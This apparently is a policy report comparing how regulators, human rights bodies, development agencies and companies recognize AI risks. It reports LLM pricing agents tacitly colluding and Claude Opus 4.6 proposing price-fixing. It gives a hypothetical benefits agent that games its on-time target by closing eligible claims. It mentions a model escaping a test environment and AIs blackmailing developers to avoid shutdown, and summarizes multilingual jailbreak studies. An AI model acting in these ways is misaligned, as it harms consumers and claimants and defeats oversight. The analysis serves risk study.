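Competition regulators are much better placed to notice AI agents that keep prices high. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) measures this kind of harm and has already warned about it.

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested whether AI pricing agents would collude without being told to in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024. They simulated a market with two sellers and had OpenAI's GPT-4 set each seller's price. In every round, an agent saw past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself, then chose a price and updated the notes. The agents could not send each other messages. Their instructions told them to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

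The market came from earlier experiments by Emilio Calvano and colleagues on simpler pricing programs. Each seller pays 1 to make a unit. The two sellers charge about 1.47 if they compete normally and about 1.92 if they act as a single monopolist. With demand scaled to 100 potential customers, each seller earns about 22 per round at the competitive price and 34 at the monopoly price.

A seller that undercuts the monopoly price can earn about 41 in one round. If its rival responds by cutting prices and both return to the competitive price, the seller gains about 7 once but loses about 11 in every later round, compared with keeping the monopoly price. Two patient sellers can therefore keep prices high without discussing it, as long as each expects the other to retaliate.

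Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times under each of two sets of instructions, for 300 rounds each time. One set told the agents not to take actions that would undermine profitability. The other reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both sets, and higher under the first. The agents' notes contained passages about the risk of starting a price war, and further tests indicated that these passages helped keep prices up. A business owner could easily write either set of instructions without intending to overcharge anyone.

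Coordination is probably easier for two copies of one model in a stable market than for many sellers using different software. But there is some evidence from real markets, though it concerns older pricing programs. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that, where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted algorithmic pricing.

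In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported a less subtle case. It had AI models run rival vending-machine businesses in a simulation and let them e-mail one another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed that they all charge the same prices, and its competitors agreed. That would be fairly easy to prosecute, because the e-mails set out an agreement.

Fish and colleagues' agents left none of the usual evidence of a cartel, such as secret meetings and messages, because they didn't need to communicate to keep prices high. American courts allow a company to watch its rivals' prices and set its own accordingly, even if everyone ends up charging more, so high prices alone do not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. A court would also find it hard to write an order against this, since it can hardly tell a shop to ignore what the shop next door charges. A California law in force since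 January 2026 bans the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, but prosecutors still have to prove the conspiracy.

The agents' notes and instructions might be better evidence than a human manager's memory. Investigators could also rerun an agent, show it a rival's price cut and see whether it retaliates. This would help them explain why prices are high, but two separate decisions would still not be an agreement.

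The FTC can also act against unfair methods of competition that fall outside section 1. But in 1984 a federal appeals court overturned an FTC order against makers of a petrol additive because the companies had neither agreed on their practices nor behaved oppressively.

The CMA can also investigate a whole market and order changes without finding that anyone broke the law. Its predecessor used this power in 2014, when it concluded that Britain's three largest cement producers were coordinating and told one of them to sell a plant. Such an investigation can take 18 months or more, while agents that changed their prices every hour would complete the 300 rounds of Fish and colleagues' experiment in less than two weeks.

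## What do human rights bodies count as harm from AI?

Human rights bodies ask whether a state, or sometimes a company, has interfered with a person's rights, such as the right to life, privacy or equal treatment, and what it has a duty to do to remedy that. Unlike in competition law, the person does not have to be a customer, so hospital patients would count as harmed if an AI model that was out of human control disabled their hospital.

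In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights applied this reasoning to facial recognition. In 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police apparently used facial recognition to identify him from pictures online, and arrested him in the underground a week later. The judges identified the rights involved, privacy and free expression, then asked whether the state had interfered with them and whether the interference was justified. Governments may limit most rights, but only by law, for a legitimate aim, and no more than necessary. The court decided that the interference was not justified and ordered Russia to pay Glukhin compensation.

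Surveillance easily fits this test. So does discrimination, because a claimant can compare how an authority treated her with how it treated others. Unfair automated decisions also fit. For example, if someone receives a letter refusing a benefit, an identifiable office sent it, and a tribunal can usually reverse the decision.

A small chance of harm to everybody fits poorly with what human rights bodies count as harm. In 1993 the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the main treaty on civil and political rights, turned away more than 6,500 Dutch citizens who had argued that a plan to station nuclear cruise missiles in their country threatened their right to life. The Committee required complainants to show that they had already been harmed or that harm was imminent. If a new AI model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 50 million people in a country, it would cause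 500 deaths on average, but nobody in the country could pass the Committee's test.

A model with a hidden, harmful aim is also hard to challenge in court before it acts on that aim, because it has not yet interfered with anyone's rights. Courts can sometimes step in before anyone has suffered an obvious injury. In 2020, after civil society groups sued, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined official records to flag likely benefit fraud. But in that case the government was already interfering with people's privacy by processing their data.

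### The risks in the documents

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) organized its 2024 taxonomy of generative AI risks around ten human rights, as Lazzaro (2024) reported in *A UN Report on AI and human rights highlights dangers*. This structure affects which risks are included. A chatbot that leaks medical records belongs under privacy, but a model that resists correction has no obvious heading until it harms someone. OHCHR's June 2026 report covers states' duties, and CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* summarizes the risks it identifies.

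The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Signatories include the EU, the UK and the US, according to LexBlog. The convention largely exempts research on systems not yet in use. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is a separate, non-binding guide to assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The newest AI report from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), published on September 30, 2026, is about police identifying people in a crowd from a camera scan. FRA's *Artificial intelligence and big data* gives a summary.

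| Document | Harms named | Nearest wording to misalignment or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| OHCHR taxonomy, 2024 | Harms to ten rights, including privacy, work and children's rights | No heading for either |
| OHCHR report, June 2026 | Discrimination, unlawful surveillance, automated denial of services, military harms | "Agentic AI", as something that makes systems harder to explain |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Discrimination, surveillance, censorship, damage to democracy | General duties of oversight and reliability |
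| HUDERIA, 2026 | Harms in 17 areas, from physical integrity to the rule of law | Interactions "not fully mediated by human control" |
| FRA report, September 2026 | Identification of people at protests and political gatherings | None in FRA's summary |
| UN rights chief's speech and letter, September 2026 | Threats to life, food, privacy, health and security | AI that "escapes its testing environment" or blackmails its developers |

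HUDERIA's lists of risk factors include "misalignment", but the word there means a mismatch between how explainable a model is and how explainable its sector requires it to be.

FRA's silence on AI escaping human control is weak evidence of a blind spot, because a report on police cameras has little reason to discuss it. The agency's staff also have plenty to do on more familiar harms. They interviewed 38 suppliers, users and experts in five countries for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. FRA found that many people working with high-risk AI did not know how to assess or reduce the risks to rights systematically, even in recruitment and social benefits.

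Binding rules have the same emphasis. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* points out that the EU's existing bans, on practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition in schools, all limit how people use AI on others rather than what a system may be capable of.

Türk, the UN rights chief, only recently became the exception in the table. In February 2026, he saw inequity, bias and discrimination as the biggest human rights risk from AI's rapid spread, according to a summary by UN News (2026). By September 7, he was telling the Human Rights Council that AI systems that escaped testing or blackmailed developers to avoid being turned off were "too powerful" (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*). The change is probably due to one of OpenAI's models breaking out of a test environment in July.

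Volker Turk's office then described the danger in terms familiar to it. The office told Reuters that the risks included disruption to services, communications and democratic systems, according to Farge in *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. Human rights staff can investigate such disruption, but the description leaves out why an AI system might cause it, which alignment researchers study.

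### A benefits agent that games its target

HUDERIA has four elements: a context-based risk analysis, consultation with the people affected, a fuller risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. Teams then repeat the review while the system is in use.

A hypothetical benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a month and promises to deal with each within ten working days. It buys an AI agent that can read files, write to claimants and close claims, and tells the agent to close as many claims as possible on time. A claim closed as incomplete counts as on time, so when a difficult claim nears its deadline, the agent asks for one more document and closes the claim if nothing arrives within two days.

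The share of claims closed on time rises from 70% to 95%. Of the 9,500 claims closed on time each month, the agent approves or refuses 8,000 and closes the other 1,500 as incomplete. People who were entitled to the money filed 900 of those incomplete claims. The agency's checkers review only approvals and refusals, and find 98% of them correct.

Scoping, the first step of HUDERIA's risk analysis, might not have caught this before launch. In this step, the team records the system's purpose, who may be affected and how far humans will intervene. The team would write that the agent's purpose is to decide claims promptly. Managers do want that, but the target rewards something slightly different, and scoping does not require the team to compare the two.

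The team then works through lists of risk factors, several of which come close to covering this case. The most promising is a question about whether the performance measures suit the use, but the Council of Europe's explanation focuses on misleading error rates and poor reporting, and doesn't mention what a system might do to score well. Another item covers systems that drift from their intended purpose, but it attributes the drift to changes in the outside world. A third covers limits that stop a system from exceeding its scope, but this agent has permission to close incomplete claims. The question about malfunction and misuse could also fail to identify the problem, since the software works and nobody is abusing it.

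Next the team maps the possible effects on people and estimates how serious, widespread, reversible and probable they are. It would almost certainly list wrongly denied benefits, one of the guide's examples. However, it would probably attribute them to bias or error and base their probability on the 2% error rate in a trial. That rate predicts about 160 mistakes a month, but the true figure is over 1,000.

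The last part of the risk analysis is triage, which determines how much more assessment the system needs. A benefits agent would normally go on to the full assessment, because its mistakes affect vulnerable people. But the guide allows a team to stop if the effects it has identified are "insignificant or unlikely". A team could therefore dismiss a possible catastrophe at this point because it is unlikely, however large it would be.

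Consultation is optional, but it may be the agency's best chance of noticing the problem. Welfare advisers who have seen human staff close files to meet a deadline might immediately ask what happens to a claimant who is in hospital when the letter arrives. The guide also tells team members to consider how their background and "institutional frame" affect their ability to recognize who could be harmed. This comes close to asking staff to look for their own blind spots, although the questions are about people they might overlook, not ways the machine might behave.

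In the fuller assessment, the team considers how each harm could come about. The guide allows the team to ask how the agent could turn away eligible people and still meet its target, but doesn't prompt them to. Anyone who did ask would probably work it out in an afternoon. The guide does prompt the team to consider cumulative effects, and 900 people a month is 10,800 a year. It also prompts them to consider whether each harm can be reversed, and the agency can't always undo an eviction by repaying the missing money.

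The mitigation plan ranks avoiding harm above reducing it, and reducing it above repairing it or paying compensation. A team that understood the cause would count only claims decided on their merits. If the team had noticed only the missing documents, it might give claimants ten days instead of two, but the agent would still have reason to find another quick way to close difficult files.

If none of this catches the fault, reviews after launch should, though perhaps slowly. If 5% of the 900 people complain, the agency gets 45 complaints a month from 10,000 claims, which its staff could easily attribute to ordinary confusion.

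Once a complaint succeeds, the rights approach works fairly well. CADE reported that OHCHR recommends a right to contest AI-assisted decisions and to have a human review them. A tribunal can reopen the claims without knowing whether the agent gamed its target or had a programming error. But the tribunal has little reason to tell the company that built the agent, even though the company may have sold it to twenty other agencies. A purchase contract could require the agency to report such faults, though OHCHR found that rules on government purchasing often lack binding human rights standards. And if staff reversed every bad closure before a claimant noticed, no one would have grounds for a complaint, even though the agent would be just as misaligned.

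### Can the right to life reach catastrophic risk?

States also have a duty to prevent harm, and some lawyers think this brings the largest AI risks within human rights law. The UN Human Rights Committee wrote in General Comment 36, its 2018 interpretation of the right to life, that states must deal with reasonably foreseeable threats. The comment discusses climate change, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons. The same committee had turned the Dutch complainants away, so a state may have a duty to reduce a danger even when no individual can bring a complaint about it. The law professor Vasilka Sancin cites the comment to introduce research on what the right to life requires of states that develop or use AI.

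OHCHR applied similar reasoning to AI in June 2026. According to García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, it argued that a state's duty begins when harm is foreseeable, so governments cannot plead ignorance of risks that scientists have documented. If a government can't adequately assess or reduce a serious risk, it may have to do without the system. García Salamanca thinks this effectively makes states prove that a system is safe, instead of making individuals prove harm. But OHCHR tied this precaution to sensitive uses such as welfare, policing, migration and the military, which is quite different from regulating how a company trains a frontier model. It also proposed no binding way to make states comply.

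Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states must regulate existential risk from AI. They hold that the precautionary principle, under which governments should act on a serious threat before the science is certain, is a general principle of international law. Combined with the right to life, it would oblige states to act on AI. This argument depends heavily on the legal status of precaution, and the United States, where most frontier AI companies are based, has long denied that precaution is a binding rule of customary law. Applying the right to life to AI has become easier to defend, because governments can less easily call a danger unforeseeable when the companies themselves warn of it.

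Climate cases are probably the best guide to how courts would respond to AI cases. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an association of older Swiss women, finding that Switzerland had done too little about climate change. It rejected the claims of four individual members because the effects on them were not serious enough. In May 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights called for "enhanced due diligence" in an advisory opinion. This standard includes forward-looking risk assessment and independent monitoring, and OHCHR applied it to AI. Judges in an AI case would have a few incidents and a wide range of expert guesses to rely on, rather than the decades of warming measurements available in the climate cases.

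Courts have said very little about AI itself. Siskova and Medvedieva found that the European Court had no opportunity to analyse AI's direct effects on human rights in its cases on data protection and digital technology, although *Glukhin* came close. Shany warns against relying on judges to stretch old treaties. He thinks this could overload rights that governments wrote for other purposes and still miss some features specific to AI, such as the opacity of its decisions.

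Slower losses of control might fit better under the right to take part in public affairs. If ministries handed so many decisions to AI systems that a newly elected government could no longer change policy, people would still vote, but their votes would have less effect. HUDERIA's pages on democracy deal mainly with disinformation, manipulation and intimidation, so a team using them could easily miss this kind of harm.

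Türk came closer in an open letter on September 14. He described a world "on the cusp of irreversible change", according to Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026). Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reported that he objected to any company deciding alone "which risks the world must accept" and worried that young adults would inherit the results without having had a say. He asked the states that host these companies to require incident reports and human rights checks, and to verify what models can do. An argument based on participation would require governments to decide openly how much risk to accept, but it wouldn't set a limit on that risk.

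## What risks do development agencies look for in AI?

Development agencies aim to reduce poverty and widen opportunity, and their funders judge them largely by the projects they deliver and the people they reach. The World Bank's goal is to help countries provide health services to 1.5 billion people by 2030. An agency that measured AI advice for farmers this way would treat lack of access as a failure, but would count a farmer who got bad advice as reached.

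Development agencies put exclusion from AI first on their lists of risks. In its 2026 report on AI, the World Bank warns that countries without an active policy could lose "economic dynamism and global relevance" before turning to the risks of using the technology. The report describes a large gap in adoption, with nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries having adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. Of the 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026.

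Anyone might put exclusion first on figures like these, so the ranking is only weak evidence that the mandate shaped it. The question the Bank's economists set aside is more informative. They mention that leading AI companies seem to expect AI that matches people at almost any task, but they decline to predict whether or when it will arrive and turn to the "more practical question" of how countries can use AI to improve lives. Like the UN Foundation, they state in writing what they are leaving out.

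Other agencies have similar worries. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) adds a concern about people giving up their own agency when they believe AI hype. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, focuses on the divide between rich and poor countries. In 2023 the UK announced £38 million for AI for Development, a programme it runs with Canada's International Development Research Centre. One aim was to bring the benefits of AI to 700 million speakers of 46 African languages.

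| Agency or programme | Main risks | Nearest concern to model misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank | Missing the benefits, dependence on a few suppliers, lost outsourcing jobs, bias, fraud, surveillance | False advice, performance that declines over time, harmful output after retraining |
| UNDP | Exclusion, loss of human agency, harm to sustainability | People handing over choices because of hype |
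| UNCTAD | Concentrated benefits, effects on up to 40% of jobs, 118 countries without a voice in AI governance | Technology companies' motives |
| AI for Development | African languages and researchers left out | Support for research and rules on safe AI |

The World Bank comes closest to addressing alignment in its advice on testing. The first question on its checklist for organizations adopting an AI tool is whether the model shares their goals, which is also where an alignment researcher would start. The Bank tells them to find out what the model is "maximizing". Doing so could have revealed that the benefits agent was closing difficult claims to meet its target, a problem that HUDERIA's scoping step might have missed. But the Bank's own examples are mostly of tools that predict badly or don't suit local conditions, and a busy official could easily answer the question with the project's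 name, without checking what the model maximizes.

### A farming chatbot, from approval to use

In 2018 a phone service called Ama Krushi began advising farmers in the Indian state of Odisha. According to the World Bank, the state government took it over in 2022, when it had about 3 million users. The service, since renamed Krushi Samruddhi, has added AI and reaches more than 7 million farmers. A randomized evaluation in 2025 found better farming practices, larger harvests and fewer severe crop losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost. Advice by phone can cost as little as $0.15 per farmer a year, while visits from a human adviser cost $30 to $35.

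Funders have good reason to value results like Ama Krushi's, but the Bank groups them with those of automated phone services and treats generative AI as a later development. The trial therefore provides little evidence about chatbots that compose their own answers. These chatbots can make up false information, which the Bank considers the most serious risk in farm advice because a wrong pesticide dose can ruin a crop or poison someone.

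If Odisha borrowed from the World Bank to build a chatbot of that kind, the Bank would apply its Environmental and Social Framework, in force since 2018, before approving the loan. The state would have to assess possible harm, consult the people affected and set up a way for them to complain. One of the framework's standards covers pesticides, so a reviewer would probably ask which products the project promotes. But the reviewer would not have to check what the chatbot tells farmers who ask how much to spray.

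The AI-specific checks are in the 2026 report, which advises governments but does not bind them. The state would first decide what the model should achieve, then test it on questions from the places where farmers will use it and compare the model's answers with those of experts. The World Bank says officials should not deploy a model that fails this test and should ideally define failure in advance.

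This is the check most likely to reveal a problem with a local language, provided that officials look at each language separately. Suppose farmers ask a million questions in a season, 90% in Odia, the main language, and 10% in Kui, which people speak in the state's hills. If 2% of the Odia answers and 20% of the Kui answers are wrong, the overall error rate is:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

The chatbot would pass a 5% limit and still give Kui speakers 20,000 wrong answers.

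A model that misleads people by agreeing with them is harder to catch. It might give the right pesticide dose when an expert's test question asks for it, but agree with a farmer who writes that his neighbour doubles the dose and that this must be right. The Bank does recommend test questions that resemble real use as closely as possible, and a few hundred messages from a pilot would probably include some like the farmer's. It also recommends human review of risky answers and adversarial testing before launch, in which testers try to get dangerous advice out of the model.

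After launch, officials would track how many farmers use the chatbot, whether they trust it and how satisfied they are. These figures would reveal a chatbot that nobody can understand, but they could make one that flatters farmers look like a success, much as thumbs-up clicks did for GPT-4o. Finally, officials would compare farmers who have the chatbot with farmers who don't. This trial can detect a fall in average harvests, though only after a season or more, and it could miss a few poisonings among thousands of farmers who did well.

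### Safety training across languages

An accuracy test would also miss some failures of a model's safeguards. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but most of the training examples are in English and a few other widely used languages. A model can therefore understand a dangerous request in Zulu but not reliably refuse it.

In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach showed that translating harmful requests into less widely used languages could get around the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They translated 520 harmful requests with Google Translate and counted how often the model gave harmful help. It did so less than 1% of the time in English and 53% of the time in Zulu. An attacker who tried each request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani would have succeeded at least once for 79% of them. Trying a group of widely used languages instead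 would have worked for about 11%, so having several attempts explains only a small part of the higher success rate.

People who mean no harm can run into the same weakness. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Yue Deng and colleagues (2023) put 315 unsafe prompts to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in English and nine other languages, without any trick to get round the safeguards. Harmful answers were about three times as likely in the languages with the least training data, such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, as in those with the most.

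Developers have replaced these models many times since. In February 2025, government testers began a joint exercise on the question, led by Singapore's AI safety institute through the international network of these institutes. Participants from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass safeguards.

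Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and the gap varied with the language and the type of harm. The gap was much smaller than in 2023, but the tests used different prompts and models, so comparing them can't establish how fast the problem is shrinking. The testers also found that an AI model acting as judge was more reliable in some languages than in others. An agency that relied on an automated judge might therefore get its least trustworthy results for the languages it most needs to check. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud, again in several languages. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests and drew few conclusions about the models.

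Both models in the ten-language exercise date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. They are more relevant to development projects, which often choose cheap or freely available models. The World Bank names Gemma and Mistral among those that entrepreneurs can adapt to local languages and laws. The Bank expects this kind of adaptation to bring poor countries the largest benefits, but it often involves further training, which the Bank's economists warn can undo a model's built-in protections. They cite a 2023 study by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who found that even harmless training data could weaken safeguards.

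Universities and safety institutes found these weaknesses, but development agencies are unusually well placed to follow them up because they work with people who speak the languages and can make testing a condition of funding. The World Bank is piloting a national language library with Malawi's government and local media companies. A competition regulator or a frontier AI company would have much less reason to collect Malawian speech.

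Development agencies' mandate leads them to ask whom AI excludes, so their staff will notice if a chatbot works badly in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language. But if the chatbot understands Chichewa perfectly and gives dangerous instructions that it would refuse to give in English, it will still do very well on their measures of access. Adding a few dozen dangerous requests to the accuracy test would take little extra work and might reveal this problem.

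### Does waiting cost more than a mistake?

The agencies' main argument for moving quickly on AI is that people are already suffering because they lack expertise that AI could supply. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, said that AI had "thrown developing economies a lifeline, and they should seize it", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026). Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors per 10,000 people in 2019, compared with a world average of 16.7. UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns* projects that the world will reach a "very high" level of human development around 2060, about 30 years later than the agency once expected.

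Some tools seem to help. The World Bank describes a randomized trial in 40 Kenyan health facilities in which mothers with access to a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more and sought care more often. In Bangladesh, AI-assisted imaging let clinics screen nearly 40% more patients a day for an eye disease caused by diabetes. But good evidence is scarce. Of 9,762 studies of AI in health that the Bank cites, only 17 measured effects on health, quality of care or efficiency among real patients and health workers in poor settings.

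How long to test a tool depends partly on how soon anyone would notice that it was doing harm. Suppose a health chatbot would prevent 100 deaths a year if it works and cause 100 if it doesn't, and a three-month trial would reliably tell which. If the chatbot works, the trial costs 25 lives. If it doesn't, and nobody would otherwise notice for two years, the trial saves 200. With p as the chance that the chatbot is harmful, testing first saves lives on average if:

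200p > 25(1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above about 11%. If officials would notice the harm within three months anyway, p would have to exceed 50%. The case for a fast launch is therefore much stronger where someone is watching the results closely, which many poor countries lack the staff to do.

The World Bank documents a case in which a government's AI system denied a 67-year-old widow subsidized grain because it confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and civil society groups found thousands of similar exclusions. The Bank's economists use the case to warn against adopting AI prematurely and to call for safeguards from the start. This is more cautious than their overview's advice to proceed "with care but without delay".

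A case in the Indian state of Telangana gives some idea of how many households such errors can affect. Officials used an algorithm that linked government records to help decide whose food cards to cancel. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check its cancellations. By July of that year, officials had reviewed about 206,000 applications and found that some 15,500 households, or 7.5%, were eligible after all. The algorithm was an older system for matching records, not a chatbot, and nothing suggests that it pursued a goal of its own.

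Even so, they show a limit to the argument about delay. A farming chatbot offers people advice they didn't have before, so each month of testing is a month they go without it. But a system that cancels food cards takes away something people already depend on. If officials had visited each household before cancelling its card, they would have delayed the government's savings but not anyone's food.

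## Do organizations pay most attention to the AI risks experts rate most severe?

The five kinds of organization differ in what they count as harm, what evidence they accept and what they can do about it.

| Kind of body | Harm it recognizes | Evidence it accepts | Power it holds | What tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | Sudden catastrophes, faults that customers notice | Capability tests, user feedback | Change, delay or withdraw their own models | Gradual harms, harms to people who are not customers |
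| Safety institutes | Attacks using AI, loss of control | Demonstrations on one model at a time | Test and advise, but seldom block a release | Bias (in the UK), failures that need several agents |
| Competition regulators | Higher prices, worse products, less choice | Prices, market shares, agreements | Investigate, fine, stop mergers | Harm to people who bought nothing |
| Human rights bodies | Interference with a person's rights | An identifiable person affected | Advise and criticize, though some courts can bind states | Small chances of harm to everybody |
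| Development agencies | Exclusion from AI's benefits | People reached, accuracy tests, field trials | Fund and advise governments | Unsafe answers from tools that people like |

The last column is the least certain, because it rests on a few documents and cases for each kind of body. Three larger studies from 2026 counted the risks that large companies, the US federal government and US states write about, and in a fourth, experts said which AI risks are worst. None of the four compares all five kinds of body.

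All four studies use the AI Risk Repository, a list of 24 risks that Peter Slattery and colleagues distilled from dozens of earlier lists. This makes the results easy to compare, but a badly defined category would distort all of them in the same way. Three of the studies also share several researchers from MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

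*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November they saw the group's ratings and written reasons, and could change their own ratings. All three rounds were finished by 214 of the experts.

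For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Severe" harm began at about 100 casualties or $100 million in losses, and "catastrophic" harm at a million deaths or $100 billion. The experts did this once assuming nobody would add new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming people would add practical, cost-effective ones.

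Without new safeguards, five risks came out on top:

- dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or hacking, that could enable mass harm
- competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race to build and release AI at the expense of safety
- weapons and cyberattacks
- power centralization, in which whoever controls advanced AI gains power and wealth
- false information

The five highest-rated risks had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little. Which risks make the top five also depends on the measure. The experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe. For misalignment, which is not in the top five, the chance fell by 8 points to 9% with practical safeguards, so it must have been about 17% without them. The repository's definition of dangerous capabilities also includes mass harm by misaligned systems, so the experts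 probably counted some of their concern about misalignment under that heading.

The experts assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, rating both groups 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly every risk. They considered AI users and people affected by AI decisions the most vulnerable, but rated affected people's responsibility at only 2 or 3 on most risks. Aviation has a similar split, since passengers are vulnerable to crashes but don't maintain the aircraft. But aviation also has compulsory standards and liability rules that give the responsible parties a reason to protect everyone else, and Saeri and colleagues argue that the equivalents for AI are new or missing.

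Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people rated lack of transparency and 34 rated environmental harm. The ranking therefore compares the judgments of different groups, and each group had a professional reason to take its own subject seriously, like Dearborn and Simon's sales executives. When all the experts picked their three biggest concerns from the whole list, the order changed, and overreliance on AI came eighth, up from twentieth by severity. No risk got more than 27% of the experts' votes, so they hardly agreed on what to worry about most.

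The panel is also skewed toward academics. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at frontier AI companies. Some experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. If specialists in every risk exaggerate about equally, this affects the ranking of risks less than the percentages.

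The scale may affect the ranking more. It treats a million deaths and $100 billion as the same level of harm, which values a life at $100,000. Rich countries value a life at many times more when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Risks that mainly cost money could therefore reach the top of the scale more easily than risks that mainly kill people.

### What 200 large companies acknowledge

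In a second study, *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies publicly acknowledge the same 24 risks. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to look for statements that an AI risk exists or is relevant. People then checked the result for each company and each risk. A statement counted even if the company described no response to the risk.

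Of the top 100 companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The average company acknowledged about three of the 24 risks. Companies most often acknowledged discrimination (41 companies), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35). Only four acknowledged dangerous capabilities, and none acknowledged competitive dynamics or power centralization.

Saeri and colleagues compared this order with the experts' using Spearman's rho, which is 1 if two rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. They got −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28. They left out the welfare of AI systems because the expert data on it were poor. With only 23 risks to compare, the result is consistent with a weak relationship in either direction but not with a strong positive one.

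Legal caution might explain part of this. A company that admitted to racing its rivals at the expense of safety, or to gathering too much power, would give plaintiffs evidence to use against it. But removing those two risks only raises rho to about 0.03, so companies' attention still doesn't follow severity.

Comparing two risks that experts rated similarly avoids most of the problems with rankings. The experts thought discrimination and misalignment were about equally likely to cause severe or catastrophic harm (39.4% and 39.3%). They held general-purpose developers slightly more responsible for misalignment, at 4.9 out of 5 compared with 4.6 for discrimination. Yet of the 13 such developers in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. That is a large difference, although 13 companies is a small group.

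Companies were more responsive to risks that could hurt them. The experts had also rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, and a company was 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for every extra point on that five-point scale. The experts' view of who was responsible had no visible effect on which risks companies acknowledged. Operators of AI systems had their highest responsibility score, 4.7, for multi-agent risks, but only one of the 96 operators in the top 100 acknowledged those risks.

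A mandate from shareholders would produce roughly this pattern, but so would the purpose of annual reports, which made up 41% of the documents. Companies use the risk sections of these reports to tell investors what could reduce the value of their shares. A lawsuit over a biased hiring tool plainly could, but a model that harms people outside the company might not, or not soon. Google publishes both an annual report and a safety framework, and measuring its attention to misalignment would give different results depending on which document was used.

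The omission of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were left out because they were not publicly traded, matters even more. The study also excluded technical reports on individual models, so it did not count Anthropic's 60 pages on whether its models might be misaligned. People in a company may also know about a risk that its corporate documents don't mention. Google, Meta and Microsoft were all in the sample, and their staff have published research on AI safety.

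### What federal documents cover

Governments have less reason than companies to fear incriminating themselves. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 20, 2026, including bills, laws, executive orders and agency guidance. A language model had scored whether each document left out each of the 24 risks, covered it in no more than a few sentences, or clearly described measures for it, which usually took at least a paragraph.

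Hung and colleagues turned these scores into two measures. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk. Depth is the share of those documents that describe measures against it. Misalignment, for instance, came up in 38 documents, 10 of them in detail:

breadth = 38/684 ≈ 5.6%

depth = 10/38 ≈ 26%

Security weaknesses in AI systems had the greatest breadth, at 49%. No risk reached a depth of 50%, so most documents that mention a risk contain little about how to address it. The next table compares these figures with the experts' estimates and the companies' statements for the five top-rated risks and three others.

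| Risk | Experts' chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 | Top 100 companies that acknowledge it | Federal documents that mention it | Federal documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 54% | 4 | 123 | 40 |
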